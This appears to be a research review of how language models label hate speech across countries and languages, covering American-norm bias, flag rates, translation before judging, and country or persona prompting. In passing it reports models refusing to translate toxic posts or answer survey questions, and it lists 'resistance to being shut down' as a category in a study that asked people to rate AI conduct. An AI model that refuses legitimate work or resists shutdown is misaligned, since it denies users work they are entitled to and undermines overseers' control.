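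No one labelled the new comments by hand, so either group could be wrong. The language models may be too strict, or the classifiers may miss newer insults because their training data ends in early 2022.

### Does more text in a language help?

Models need some exposure to a language, but beyond that, the amount of data doesn't reliably predict their scores. De Wynter and colleagues found a modest gap for languages with little online text, but the gap can be severe when a language is missing from the training data. Pangea, a multilingual model that wasn't trained on Tagalog, had an F1 of 54 in that language, the lowest of the 12 models that Ng and colleagues tested without extra training.

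In *HateDay*, models performed better where research datasets covered the same targets that people attack in real tweets (a correlation of 0.76). In India, for example, both the datasets and the tweets contain a lot of religious hate. The number of labelled posts available for a language or country did not significantly predict performance, and the correlation was negative (−0.47).

That finding suggests a small dataset about the relevant groups can be more useful than a large one about other groups. But the comparison uses only 12 samples and doesn't correct for how common hate is in each, which also affects average precision.

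The African results don't closely follow the amount of text either. Chamisa (2026), writing for Global Voices, cites a 2025 comparison, *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages*, which found that models consistently supported only Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy. In the *AfriHate* tests, GPT-4o did well in Swahili, but its best score without examples was in Yorùbá, which isn't one of those four languages. Amharic ranked only ninth out of 15.

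Chamisa concludes that moderation systems can handle less than 2% of Africa's languages. However, the comparison covered general language models, and TikTok has declined to say which African languages its moderation tools support. The article also reports that TikTok removed more than 450,000 videos from Kenya in the first quarter of 2025. That figure comes from the company's enforcement data, as reported by Business Daily Africa, and includes correct and mistaken removals.

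Human moderators can face the same language barrier. In 2026, the Christian Science Monitor interviewed a former TikTok moderator in Kenya who spoke Amharic but had to judge videos in many languages he didn't know. If nothing looked wrong, he usually left a video up unless many users had reported it. A model trained on such decisions would partly learn which videos people report, regardless of what is said in them.

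## Are American norms the cause of the gap?

American norms may be part of the cause, but no study has separated their effect from three other explanations. Labels from other countries may be noisier, models may not understand some of the content, or a model may happen to flag content about as often as American annotators do. Noise seems too small to explain the largest gaps. The flag rate could explain much of GPT-4o's lean toward American annotators' judgments of memes, but the meme study doesn't report the figure needed to check.

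| Explanation | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| American norms | The model sides with US labels both on items that only Americans call hate and on items that only Americans accept, even when the votes are clear. |
| Noisier local labels | Accuracy is lowest where local annotators disagree most with each other, and the gap closes on unanimous items. |
| Failure to understand | Accuracy is lowest for unfamiliar languages and local references, and stronger models close the gap. |
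| Flag rate | Accuracy is highest for countries that flag about as often as the model, and errors for other countries run mostly in one direction. |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once.

### Noisier local labels

Any model will match a country's labels less often if the annotators there often disagree, which could explain the overall gap. In both CREHate and Multi3Hate, American annotators agreed with each other the most, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched their labels best.

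But the differences in agreement seem too small to produce the gaps. A rough calculation for CREHate shows why:

1. Lee and colleagues measured a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46 in the United States and 0.34 in Singapore. Taking alpha as the reliability of a single vote, the average of five votes has a reliability of about 0.81 in the United States and 0.72 in Singapore.
2. Since correlations shrink with the square root of reliability, a model that reflected both countries' views equally well would correlate with the Singaporean labels about 0.945 times as strongly as with the American ones.
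3. If about half the posts are hateful, GPT-4's accuracy of 80.6% on US labels corresponds to a correlation of about 0.61. Multiplying this by 0.945 gives 0.58, which corresponds to an accuracy of 79%.

Noise would therefore lower GPT-4's score in Singapore by a little under two points, but the actual gap was six points. The gap also widened on posts with unanimous votes, where it should have closed if noise were the cause. For American and Indian labels in Multi3Hate, the same calculation attributes less than one point of the 12.7-point gap to noise.

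Indian labels are also nearly as easy to learn as American ones. Bui and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2-VL 7B, on each country's labels in turn and tested it on memes it hadn't seen. Training on US labels raised its accuracy on them from 67.4% to 71.5%, and training on Indian labels raised its accuracy on those from 62.3% to 69.4%. The gap between the two countries therefore shrank from 5.1 percentage points to 2.1, which should not have happened if noise had caused most of it.

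The best support for the noise explanation comes from a different kind of judgment. In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) recruited 60 people, five for each of 12 countries, to judge the conduct of AI systems. Each person read 31 short scenarios and answered "yes", "partially" or "no" to whether the AI showed a certain behaviour, such as political bias, stereotyping or resistance to being shut down. The team compared these 1,860 labels with the judgments of Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1.

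All four models agreed most with annotators in the countries where annotators agreed most with each other. Both kinds of agreement were high in Nigeria, where agreement among annotators was 0.54 on a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, compared with 0.36 in the United States, 0.15 in the United Kingdom, 0.13 in India and 0.10 in France. If the models were mainly applying American norms, we would expect them to agree most with Americans.

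The team grouped the scenarios under 11 questions, such as whether accurate statistics can amount to a stereotype, and the majority answer differed between countries on all but one. But with an agreement of 0.10 among five people, the French majority often depended on who took part, so no model could match it reliably.

CuBEs provides only indirect evidence about offensive content because it concerns AI conduct. Its scenarios are all in English, and five people are a small sample of a country. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote a separate localised version of the scenarios for each country's annotators, with a short justification for each possible answer. The Nigerian scenarios may have been clearer than the French ones, which would raise agreement among the Nigerian annotators and between them and the models.

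### Failure to understand the content

A task that leaves little room for differing norms can show whether models understand a language. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), three models judged whether a chatbot had complied with or refused a request for misinformation. They typically agreed with human annotators on more than 85% of replies, including those in English, Arabic, French and Turkish. Agreement was lower and more variable in Igbo. The models probably had trouble reading Igbo, since Nigerian norms are unlikely to change what counts as a refusal.

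Poor understanding of a language can make a model too strict or too lenient. *Explain the Flag* (2026) tested a hate speech detection system with two different language models in English, French and Greek. With both models, a larger share of the flags was wrong in Greek than in English or French. The paper attributes this to the smaller amount of Greek text available for training.

Models made the opposite mistake in Bengali. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), they missed about 80% of 46 posts that human annotators had labelled hateful. They also missed 75% of sarcastic posts, often choosing a default label such as "no" or "neutral". This may reflect a tendency to choose the safest label as well as trouble with Bengali.

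A model that misunderstands a post can also appear to favor US labels. Suppose a post contains a Singaporean insult that neither the model nor American annotators know. Both will probably consider the post harmless, so the model will match the American label without sharing any American norm.

If models leaned towards US labels mainly because they understood local content poorly, the lean should be largest on locally written posts. In CREHate, GPT-4's lean was smaller on those posts than on posts from mainly American sources. In Multi3Hate, GPT-4o leaned most towards US labels on English memes, which it could read best, and larger models leaned more than smaller ones. These patterns suggest that poor understanding lowers a model's accuracy in general but doesn't cause most of the lean. However, the memes all came from English-speaking users, so they are a limited test of how models handle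 unfamiliar local references.

### A flag rate that suits one country

A model with no cultural preference can still agree more with some countries' annotators than with others', because it flags a similar share of items. Suppose a model flags 45 of 100 memes and Chinese annotators flag 63. Even if the annotators flag all of the model's 45, they also flag 18 that it doesn't, so the two can agree on at most 82 memes. In general, agreement can't exceed 1 minus the difference between the two flag rates.

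The table shows this formula's results for Multi3Hate. The last column comes from a test in which Bui and colleagues gave GPT-4o the memes' captions without the images.

| Country | Share of memes labelled hate | Highest possible agreement if a model flags 45% | Highest possible agreement if a model flags 65% | GPT-4o's accuracy from captions alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 51% | 94% | 86% | 65.4% |
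| Mexico | 55% | 90% | 90% | 60.8% |
| Germany | 59% | 86% | 94% | 58.3% |
| India | 60% | 85% | 95% | 56.7% |
| China | 63% | 82% | 98% | 55.0% |

The share of memes a model flags as hateful determines which country's labels it has an advantage in matching. A model that flags 45% has an advantage with American labels, because American annotators flagged the fewest memes, while one that flags 65% has an advantage with Chinese labels.

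The caption-only test fits this explanation well. Bui and colleagues looked for memes whose captions seemed hateful only in combination with the image, so a model given only the captions probably flagged few of them. A model that never flagged anything would score 49% on US labels, 45% on Mexican, 41% on German, 40% on Indian and 37% on Chinese. GPT-4o's scores were higher but fell in the same order, as did those of three of the other four models. The exception was InternVL2, which matched Mexican labels best. A ten-point lean towards American over Chinese labels can therefore appear even when a model lacks most of the information that makes a meme hateful.

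The flag rate doesn't fully explain the results when GPT-4o was given the images. Its accuracy on English memes was lowest for India, at 63.1%, compared with 68.7% for China, even though India's flag rate of 60% is closer to the American rate than China's is. Because India's rate lies between the American and Chinese rates, the highest accuracy a model could reach for India is never the lowest of the five countries, whatever share of memes the model flags.

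Different accuracy ceilings can explain at most nine points of the gap, because American and Indian flag rates differ by nine points. GPT-4o's accuracy differed by 12.7 points, which leaves at least 3.7 points for other causes, such as norms, noise or misunderstood references. That remainder is smaller than the gap's margin of error of about six points.

But GPT-4o's flag rate explains at most nine points of the gap, and it explains that much only if GPT-4o flagged 51% of the memes or fewer. If it flagged 60% or more, its flag rate would have worked against the American labels by nine points, and the other causes would have to account for almost 22 points. The role left for American norms could therefore be small or very large, depending on GPT-4o's flag rate, which Bui and colleagues don't report.

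GPT-4o's accuracy scores give only a wide range for its flag rate. Its 75.8% accuracy on US labels means the rate was within about 24 points of the American rate. Together with its accuracy on Chinese labels, this puts the rate between 32% and 75%.

### A sharper test for American norms

When American and Indian labels differed, GPT-4o matched the American label about 69% of the time. This isn't strong evidence that GPT-4o follows American norms, because a model that never flagged anything would match the American label almost as often.

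The Indian and American labels differ on 33% of the memes, and the share labeled hateful is nine percentage points higher in India. So about 21% of all memes are hateful only by the Indian label, and about 12% only by the American one. A model that always answered "not hate" would match the American label on 21 of every 33 disputed memes, or 64%.

Researchers could distinguish American norms from leniency by checking the 12% of memes, roughly 36, that only Americans called hate. A model with American norms would flag them, but a lenient model would let most of them pass. Researchers could also set a cut-off for each country so that the model flags the same share of memes as the local annotators, and then check whether it still matches Americans best. Neither Bui and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues report the results of either test or how often their models answered "hate".

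Other studies supply some of the missing information, but not for annotators from several countries judging the same content. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* reports false-alarm and missed-hate rates for each language. It also finds that when the instructions were in the memes' own language, GPT-4o mini flagged harmless or sarcastic memes because of individual words. So the language of the prompt can change a model's flag rate.

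*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) shows why the direction of errors is useful to know. It compared a language model's labels with human ones on about 7,800 texts written by other models, and the two matched on 86.4% of them. The model called 748 texts hate that people had not, and missed 270 that people had labelled hate, so its flag rate was about six points higher than theirs. If a model were that much stricter than American annotators on the Multi3Hate memes, it would flag 57% of them. The highest agreement it could reach would then be 94% with both the US and Chinese labels, and 97–98% with the Mexican, German and Indian ones, so the flag rate would not explain a lean towards US labels.

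If a model agrees best with Multi3Hate's American annotators, the reason may partly be their older age rather than their nationality. Only 29% of them were in their twenties, compared with 60–74% of annotators in the other four countries.

### Generous ratings and the developer's country

*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model's general leniency can look like a cultural preference. The team used AI to create 626 images of food, fashion and architecture, half reflecting American culture and half mainland Chinese culture. Each image came with a question that people in the two countries might answer differently. For example, many Americans associate convenience-store food with low quality, while many Chinese people associate it with fresh, reliable meals.

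Five American and five Chinese annotators, all familiar with both cultures, answered each question on a scale from 1 to 5. Members of each group agreed well with each other, with alphas of 0.86 and 0.74. But the two groups' average ratings differed by 1.77 points per image and were slightly negatively correlated (−0.12), a disagreement that noise can't explain.

The team then tested six models, three from American developers (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout) and three from Chinese developers (GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL Flash). The table shows the models' average distance from each group's ratings.

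| Images | Distance from American ratings | Distance from Chinese ratings |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |
| All | 1.37 | 1.03 |

Overall, the models' ratings were closer to those of the Chinese annotators than to those of the Americans. Much of this is because the models rarely gave low ratings. Ratings of 1 or 2 made up only 6–16% of each model's answers. Even on the 213 images that Americans rated 2 or lower on average, only 10–24% of the models' ratings were that low. The Americans gave low ratings to many of the Chinese images and the Chinese annotators did not, so the models' higher ratings were closer to the Chinese annotators'.

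Lee, Sharma and colleagues argue that a real cultural lean remains beneath this generosity. When they told the models to judge as Americans, five of the six still rated Chinese images closer to the way Chinese annotators did. But the instruction raised the share of low ratings on images Americans disliked to only 22–27%. The models were still far more generous than the Americans, so that generosity could also explain the remaining lean.

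The developer's country made little difference. Relative to their distance from Chinese ratings, American models were about 0.1 points closer to American ratings than Chinese models were. This effect disappears when the comparison uses correlations instead of distances. On Chinese images, both groups of models were closer to the Chinese annotators. If each model knew its home culture better, the American models should have been closer to the American annotators.

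The result doesn't contradict the American lean in hate speech labels, because rating food or clothes is a different task. The team also chose many of the images because they would divide the two groups. But it shows that the apparent direction of a lean can depend on which country is more lenient about the test items.

### Survey evidence of Western bias

Researchers often cite surveys of moral values as evidence that models have Western norms. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) asked 20 models to estimate how acceptable people in a given country find certain behaviours, and compared the answers with two international surveys covering 64 countries in total. The average correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for non-Western ones.

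This shows that the models were less accurate about moral views outside the West. The prompt asked them to describe each country's norms, so the result doesn't show whether they apply Western views when no country is named.

A more direct approach is to ask a model survey questions as if it were a respondent and compare its answers with people's. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested how reliable this is. They put ten questions, on topics such as religion, abortion and national pride, to 12 models and placed the answers on the World Values Survey's cultural map alongside 88 countries. They repeated the questions and introduced them in 30 ways that varied in tone and wording.

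For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across introductions) / spread between models

A ratio above 1 means that a model's own answers vary more than the average answers of different models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%). Changing only the tone of the introduction moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries. On a question about homosexuality, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer with 25 of the 29 other introductions.

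Nguyen and Ahmad still found the Western pattern. All ten models that they could place on the map were in the half that stresses self-expression, where most Western countries are. The noise ratio compares noise with differences *between models*, so it will be high if all models give similar answers, even if those answers are clearly Western. The high ratios are therefore a good reason to distrust claims that one model is culturally closer to Sweden and another to Canada, but a weaker reason to doubt that models in general lean towards Western values.

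The cause of the pattern is less clear. Three sizes of Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, also landed in the self-expression half, though they should have been closer to China if the training data's country of origin determined a model's values. The researchers couldn't place AceGPT, a model trained further on Arabic text, because it always refused to answer the question about national pride. When they filled in a neutral answer, the nearest countries were in East Asia and Eastern Europe, not the Arab world. Nguyen and Ahmad therefore suspect that the questions, which were all in English, contribute to the Western result. Several of the models were also small.

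Survey answers are also only indirect evidence of how a model labels harmful content. A model could express liberal views on homosexuality and still miss an insult against gay people, or flag a harmless joke about them.

### Where a lean could come from

A model could acquire American norms at several stages of training. The earliest is pretraining, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. If most of that text reflects American debates, the model may learn which remarks Americans treat as offensive. This could explain why, in Multi3Hate, even the Chinese model Qwen2-VL matched US labels more closely than those from other countries. A Chinese developer can train on a lot of English text, so the developer's country doesn't reliably indicate what is in a model's training data.

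Later, developers pay people to rate the model's answers and use the ratings for further training. If most of the raters are American, their judgments could shift the model's. Outsiders usually can't check this. *Jury Duty* couldn't determine what caused the small difference between its American and Chinese models because it had no access to the training text or rater pools of any of the six models it tested. Public safety datasets include some information about raters, but Saakyan and colleagues point out that the datasets record raters' birthplace, residence or nationality, not which culture they identify with.

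Developers also write policies on what a model should flag or refuse, for example on whether attacks on political parties count as hate. Safety policies may also affect how models answer surveys. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion whichever introduction was used, which Nguyen and Ahmad attribute to its safety training.

No experiment appears to have isolated the effect of any of these stages. To do that, researchers would need to train copies of the same model that differ in only one respect, such as the nationality of the raters, and compare the copies on items that people in the two countries rate differently.

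Bui and colleagues came closest to testing whether American norms cause the gap. They trained copies of Qwen2-VL 7B on the same memes, each with a different country's labels. For every country, the copy trained on local labels was the most accurate. Against Indian labels, for example, the Indian-trained copy scored 69.4% and the American-trained copy 65.9%. Against US labels, they scored 69.5% and 71.5%, respectively.

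Training labels can therefore probably create a lean of a few points, although the differences are small for a test with 300 memes. Part of that lean may come from the flag rate, because the Chinese labels mark 63% of the memes as hateful and a model trained on them also learns that rate. The experiment can't show whether GPT-4o's lean came from its raters, since Bui and colleagues added their labels to a model that had already completed all its earlier training.

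## Does translating into English before judging help?

Translating posts into English often helps small classifiers built to detect toxic text, but there is little evidence that it helps language models. In one test, GPT-3.5 got lower F1 scores on translated posts than on the originals in Italian, Chinese and mixed English-Tamil. In another, a small Llama model did slightly better with translation, but some of the test's labels look unreliable. Both tests measured agreement with human labels, but not whether translation moves a model's judgments towards local norms or only towards those of an English-speaking reader.

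### How translate-then-judge works

The method reverses the meme tests, which translated content out of English. It has three steps:

1. A translation system, or the language model itself, turns the post into English.
2. A model labels the English text, usually without seeing the original.
3. The platform or researcher applies that label to the original post.

Translating into English first might help because language models learn mostly from English text, and developers have put more work into detecting toxic English than toxic Thai or Amharic. A company that translates everything also needs only one good English classifier. But the judge can't recover anything lost in translation. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that such losses are especially likely with dialects and posts that mix languages, and that translation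 can add toxicity as well as hide it.

### What translation does to an insult

In *Is Hate Lost in Translation?*, Chan, Nguyen and Joshi (2024) had GPT-3.5 translate an Italian post whose writer says they haven't read anything but that, when in doubt, "Sala ricchione". "Ricchione" is a southern Italian slur for a gay man. GPT-3.5's translation was that Sala "is a rich man", apparently because it confused the slur with "ricco" ("rich"). It then labelled its own translation as not hateful, although human annotators had labelled the original post as hateful. Most English readers would agree with GPT-3.5's label, because the translation contains nothing hateful.

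A post in mixed English and Tamil asked whether a man was a "9", slang for a transgender person, but the translation turned this into the compliment "you are a 9 out of 10". Mistranslation can also make a harmless post look hateful. GPT-3.5 translated a blasphemous Italian curse literally, then labelled it an attack on gay or transgender people, though Italians use it simply to express anger.

A more common problem may be that translation keeps the insult but makes it milder. In *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches*, Usman, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) found that Google Translate had turned "hijo de puta" ("son of a bitch") into "jerk", and "¡Qué mierda de gente!" (roughly "What shitty people!") into "What bad people!". They link about a fifth of the Spanish errors they examined to translation. Their manual check of translated slang evidently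 missed some mistranslations.

Translation can also introduce errors. Aliya Bhatia of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation in Washington, told Fortune (2025) that models "simply make up a translation" for unfamiliar words.

A language model may refuse to translate a toxic post. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities, identifies this as a key risk with Llama 3.1 8B. Extra training on translation reduced refusals in all 17 languages tested but improved toxicity detection in only 11. The wording of the request may also matter. When Kara-Isitt and colleagues told models to act as professional translators and not to soften anything, Llama 3.1 8B refused to translate only two of about 4,500 posts, and GPT-4o refused 23.

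### Direct and translated judging compared

Despite its title, the study by Usman and colleagues doesn't show whether translation helps. The team collected 10,193 tweets in English, Urdu and Spanish, and three native speakers labelled each one. The team then used Google Translate to translate the tweets from each language into the other two, so much of the translation was not into English. The best F1 scores were 0.87 for English and 0.85 for Spanish, both from GPT-3.5, and 0.81 for Urdu, from Qwen2.5 72B.

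Usman and colleagues compare these scores with those of a support vector machine, an older method based here on word counts. The support vector machine scored 0.78 in Spanish and 0.77 in Urdu. But it also used the translated collection, so the comparison shows the benefit of a better model, not of translation. The study did not test any model on the untranslated tweets as a control.

The scores for each language are also hard to interpret. Every test set contains 2,039 tweets, a fifth of the whole collection. A fifth of the Urdu tweets would be only about 640, so the "Urdu" score probably covers tweets from all three languages, most of them translated *into* Urdu.

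Chan and colleagues directly compared GPT-3.5's judgments of whether posts were hateful towards LGBTQIA+ people, first in the original language and then in GPT-3.5's own English translation. The flag rates below are calculated from the precision and recall they report (flag rate = share of hateful posts × recall / precision).

| Posts | Hateful according to annotators | F1, original | F1, translated | Flag rate, original | Flag rate, translated |
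|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 40% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 79% | 62% |
| Chinese | 38% | 0.75 | 0.68 | 38% | 35% |
| English-Tamil | 11% | 0.36 | 0.32 | 19% | 9% |

GPT-3.5 flagged fewer posts after translation in all three cases, as one would expect if translation softens insults. In Italian, it had been flagging far too many posts, but translation reduced correct and false flags by about the same proportion. Recall fell from 89% to 68%, while precision stayed at about 45%.

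For the English-Tamil posts, translation lowered F1 but raised accuracy from about 81% to 87%. Accuracy rose because most of the posts are harmless and the model flagged fewer of them; a model that flagged none would reach 89%.

Chan and colleagues also report that agreement with the Chinese labels fell after translation, from a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 to 0.25. The 0.25 is probably a copying error, because it is identical to their value for translated English-Tamil posts, and their precision and recall imply a kappa of about 0.50.

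Training on labelled examples helped more when the posts stayed in their original language. After this training, GPT-3.5 had an F1 of 0.84 on original Italian posts and 0.74 on translated ones. The scores were 0.81 and 0.77 for Chinese, and 0.54 and 0.40 for English-Tamil.

### A broader test with small classifiers

*Translate, then Detect* covers far more languages, but mostly tests small classifiers trained to detect toxic text. It measures their performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random toxic text a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the best result of each kind for ten of the 17 languages.

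| Language | Direct, classifier trained on other data | Direct, classifier trained on similar data | Translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | none available | 0.85 |
| Thai | 0.57 | none available | 0.67 |
| Portuguese | 0.69 | none available | 0.79 |
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Spanish | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Arabic | 0.92 | none available | 0.89 |
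| Amharic | none available | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Hindi | 0.46 | none available | 0.44 |
| Telugu | 0.43 | none available | 0.49 |

In 13 of 16 languages, translating posts into English before classifying them worked better than using direct classifiers trained on other data. Against direct classifiers trained on similar data, translation did better in three of seven languages and tied in two. Translating is therefore often a good choice for a platform with no labelled posts in a language, but it may not help a platform that has them.

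Four of the 13 wins mean little, because translation won in Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu with an AUC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Hindi also scored below 0.5, and all five languages come from one dataset with thousands of comments in each. Results this consistently below chance suggest a problem with the labels, such as "toxic" and "harmless" being swapped. Hebrew, from another dataset, also scored below 0.5. Without these six languages, translation won in nine of the remaining ten, all but Arabic.

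The study also tested Llama 3.1 8B as a judge, both on the original text and on its own English translations. Judging the translations was slightly more accurate overall, and more accurate in six of seven languages with little online text. Those seven may be Amharic, Hebrew and the five Indian languages, which have the least web text in the study. If so, most of the evidence that translation helps a language model comes from the datasets with suspect labels.

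For the small classifiers, by contrast, translation helped more in languages with plenty of text, where translators are better. *Translate, then Detect* therefore warns that the method could widen the gap between well-served and poorly served languages.

### Dialects and newer models

The Arabic exception makes sense if the direct classifier already handled the posts well. The posts are in Levantine Arabic, and the classifier had been trained on toxic text in several languages, including Arabic. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) found a similar effect with exam questions in five Arabic dialects. Translating them into English lowered the accuracy of a model adapted to Arabic by 1.6 to 7.4 percentage points, or 4.2 on average.

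*BanTH* (2024) found mixed results from instructing GPT-4o to translate Latin-script Bangla into English. Without the instruction, the model relied on hateful words, which worked for open hate but missed subtler insults. With it, the model translated more literally and often mislabelled posts containing regional words that have no English equivalent.

Changing the translator made little difference in a small test on 200 Bengali comments (Hossain, Roy and Das, 2025, *Evaluation of Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models and Geographical Contextualization*). F1 stayed between 47 and 50 across three translators. However, the judge, a small model built for programming, was right on only about a third of the comments, so it may have been too weak to benefit from better translations.

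The Urdu study by Kara-Isitt and colleagues is the most relevant for newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured how often labels changed after translation, but they don't report whether the new labels matched the human ones more often. They could probably check this without collecting new data, because every post has a human label. There is no good evidence yet on whether translation helps strong models from 2025 or 2026 judge harmful content more accurately.

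### Accuracy and local norms

Translation can make a model more accurate against local labels without bringing its judgments closer to local norms. If a model misses an insult in Thai but detects it in English, translation will raise its accuracy against Thai annotators' labels, but it would also raise its accuracy against the labels of Americans who read the translation.

Even a perfect translation can lose a phrase's local meaning, so the model may judge it as an English reader would. In *Lost in Translation*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Nicholas and Bhatia (2023) give the example of "Bangladeshi Muslim" in Assamese, a language of northeast India. The phrase only describes someone's origin and religion in English, but in Assam it can be coded hate speech because it casts local Muslims as foreigners.

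The comparisons of direct and translated judging have measured only accuracy, each against one set of labels per language. To measure how closely the model's judgments follow local norms, researchers would need posts labelled by both local and American annotators. They could then check which group's labels the model matches more often after translation.

Judging content in English may improve a model's agreement with American annotators more than with local ones. On the five-country meme dataset, when GPT-4o judged the English versions of the memes instead of the Hindi ones, its accuracy rose by 6.1 points on American labels but fell by 2.3 points on Indian labels. With English instead of Mandarin, its accuracy rose by 4.5 points on American labels and 0.6 points on Chinese labels.

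The English captions were the originals, not translations, so this doesn't directly test translating before judging. The Hindi memes were also harder for GPT-4o to read, and the changes measured against local labels could easily be due to chance.

### The 2023 case against English-centred systems

Nicholas and Bhatia made a broader case against relying on models trained mainly on English to moderate other languages. They argued that such models:

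- learn from machine-translated text that contains errors and words no native speaker would use;
- miss the local context of what people write;
- can't work equally well in every language, because adding languages leaves less capacity for each;
- fail in ways that are hard to detect and fix.

Some of their evidence is now out of date. They wrote that multilingual models detected hate speech no better than random guessing in some languages. Their source, *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021), tested models on tweets in English, Italian, Portuguese, Polish and Spanish. But in the 2026 tests by Ng and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 did well even in Tamil and Thai.

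The criticism still applies to some systems built for moderation. *CultureGuard* (2025) compared two safety classifiers based on the same model. The one trained on English data had an average F1 of 64 across languages, while the one trained on multilingual data had 82. In *SingGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 3 caught only 29% of the unsafe prompts in RTP-LX, the 28-language dataset of toxic prompts, although 95% of its flags were correct.

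Newer models have done less to weaken the argument about local context. Nicholas and Bhatia point out that the Basque word for "dove", "uso", can be an insult to a man's masculinity, while English speakers associate doves with peace. A stronger model may recognize the insult in Basque, but if it receives only the English translation, it has only the word "dove" to judge. They recommend that companies disclose which languages their models moderate, provide human review, and involve local speakers at every stage, from collecting the data to testing the system.

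## Can a model be made to judge as people in a given country would?

A model can be made to match local people's judgments only in part, and mainly with local data. Training a model on a country's labels has brought it closer to that country's annotators, usually by a few percentage points. Notes on local references and a few labelled examples may also help. Naming a country or describing a local person changes many of a model's judgments, but there is little evidence that the new judgments match local people's better. Most of this research used small models or models from 2023 and 2024.

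As with translation, higher agreement with local annotators may only mean that a model has become better at spotting hate in general. Few studies of these methods check for this by also scoring the model against another country's labels.

### Naming a country or language

Country prompting is the simplest method because it only adds a few words to the prompt. It didn't improve the accuracy of GPT-4 on CREHate, or of GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL on the Multi3Hate memes.

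Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024) got better results with a different wording in *Hate Personified*. They told the model where a post came from ("The following statement was made in Singapore") and then asked whether it was hateful. They tested FlanT5-XXL on all of CREHate and GPT-3.5 on 500 of its posts, and used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement with the named country's labels.

FlanT5-XXL's agreement rose for all five countries, most clearly for South Africa. GPT-3.5 still agreed less with South African and Singaporean annotators than with American, British and Australian ones. Masud and colleagues recommend adding the country or language to the prompt, since platforms often already have this information.

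However, FlanT5-XXL's improvement may have little to do with the countries. The researchers compared each country's prompt only with a prompt that named no country, so naming the wrong country might have worked as well. Another experiment suggests that almost any addition to the prompt changes this model's judgments. With the plain question, its kappa against CREHate's overall majority labels was 0.30. When the researchers added that someone had annotated the post as hateful, kappa rose to between 0.39 and 0.46, and it was 0.42 whether that person was described as a man, a woman, a Hindu or someone with a PhD.

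Every prompt included the statement that the person had annotated the post as hateful, so the statement gave the model no information about any particular post. It probably worked by changing how often the model flagged posts. With these prompts, FlanT5-XXL flagged 39–61% of the posts, and the majority labels mark 45% as hate. When the statement was changed to say that the person had annotated the post as *not* hateful, the model flagged at most 3% of posts and kappa fell to almost zero. Naming a country could have a similar, milder effect.

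In a test with 500 posts per language, Masud and colleagues also told GPT-3.5 which language each post was in. The table shows kappa with and without this information.

| Language | English prompt, no cue | English prompt, language named | Native-language prompt, no cue | Native-language prompt, language named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| French | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
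| German | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Hindi | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Agreement rose in every case, although the language was already clear from the posts themselves. Each language had only one set of labels, so the cue may simply have helped GPT-3.5 interpret the posts better.

The native-language prompts did worse partly because GPT-3.5 often failed to give a usable answer. With the plain Arabic prompt, it gave unusable answers to 222 of the 500 posts, and Masud and colleagues multiplied each kappa by the share of usable answers. Without that penalty, kappa for this prompt would be about 0.25, still far below the 0.58 with English instructions.

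### Describing a local person

Persona prompting tells a model to answer as a particular kind of person. Masud and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge CREHate posts as someone of a given gender, ethnicity, religion, education or political leaning. The share of posts it flagged ranged from 43% as an irreligious person to 64% as a Black or Middle Eastern person. Its agreement with the overall majority labels (kappa) ranged from 0.48 to 0.61, compared with 0.52 when it was given no persona. Because they scored every persona against those same labels, the "liberal" persona's top score of 0.61 doesn't show that the model judged as liberals do.

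Personas can push a model in the opposite direction from real people. In a survey for *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, 293 people labelled 20 posts and gave their Myers–Briggs personality type. "Feeling" types tended to mark more posts as hate than "thinking" types did. In the paper's tests of four small models, however, analytical personas made the models more confident that a post was hateful. The personas also had very large effects. With Qwen2.5-7B, two personas that differed in a single trait led to opposite labels on 63% of the posts in one dataset.

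Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, tested whether a model detects hate better when it is told to answer as a member of the targeted group. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini 1,200 machine-written statements about six groups. For statements about Muslims, for example, they compared a Muslim persona with a Catholic one. With these simple personas, the one from the targeted group was more accurate for every group. It generally missed less hate but wrongly flagged more statements that weren't hateful.

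The labels came from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, not specifically from members of the six groups. The result therefore shows that in-group personas matched a general panel better, possibly because they flagged more, but not that a model playing a Muslim judges as Muslims do.

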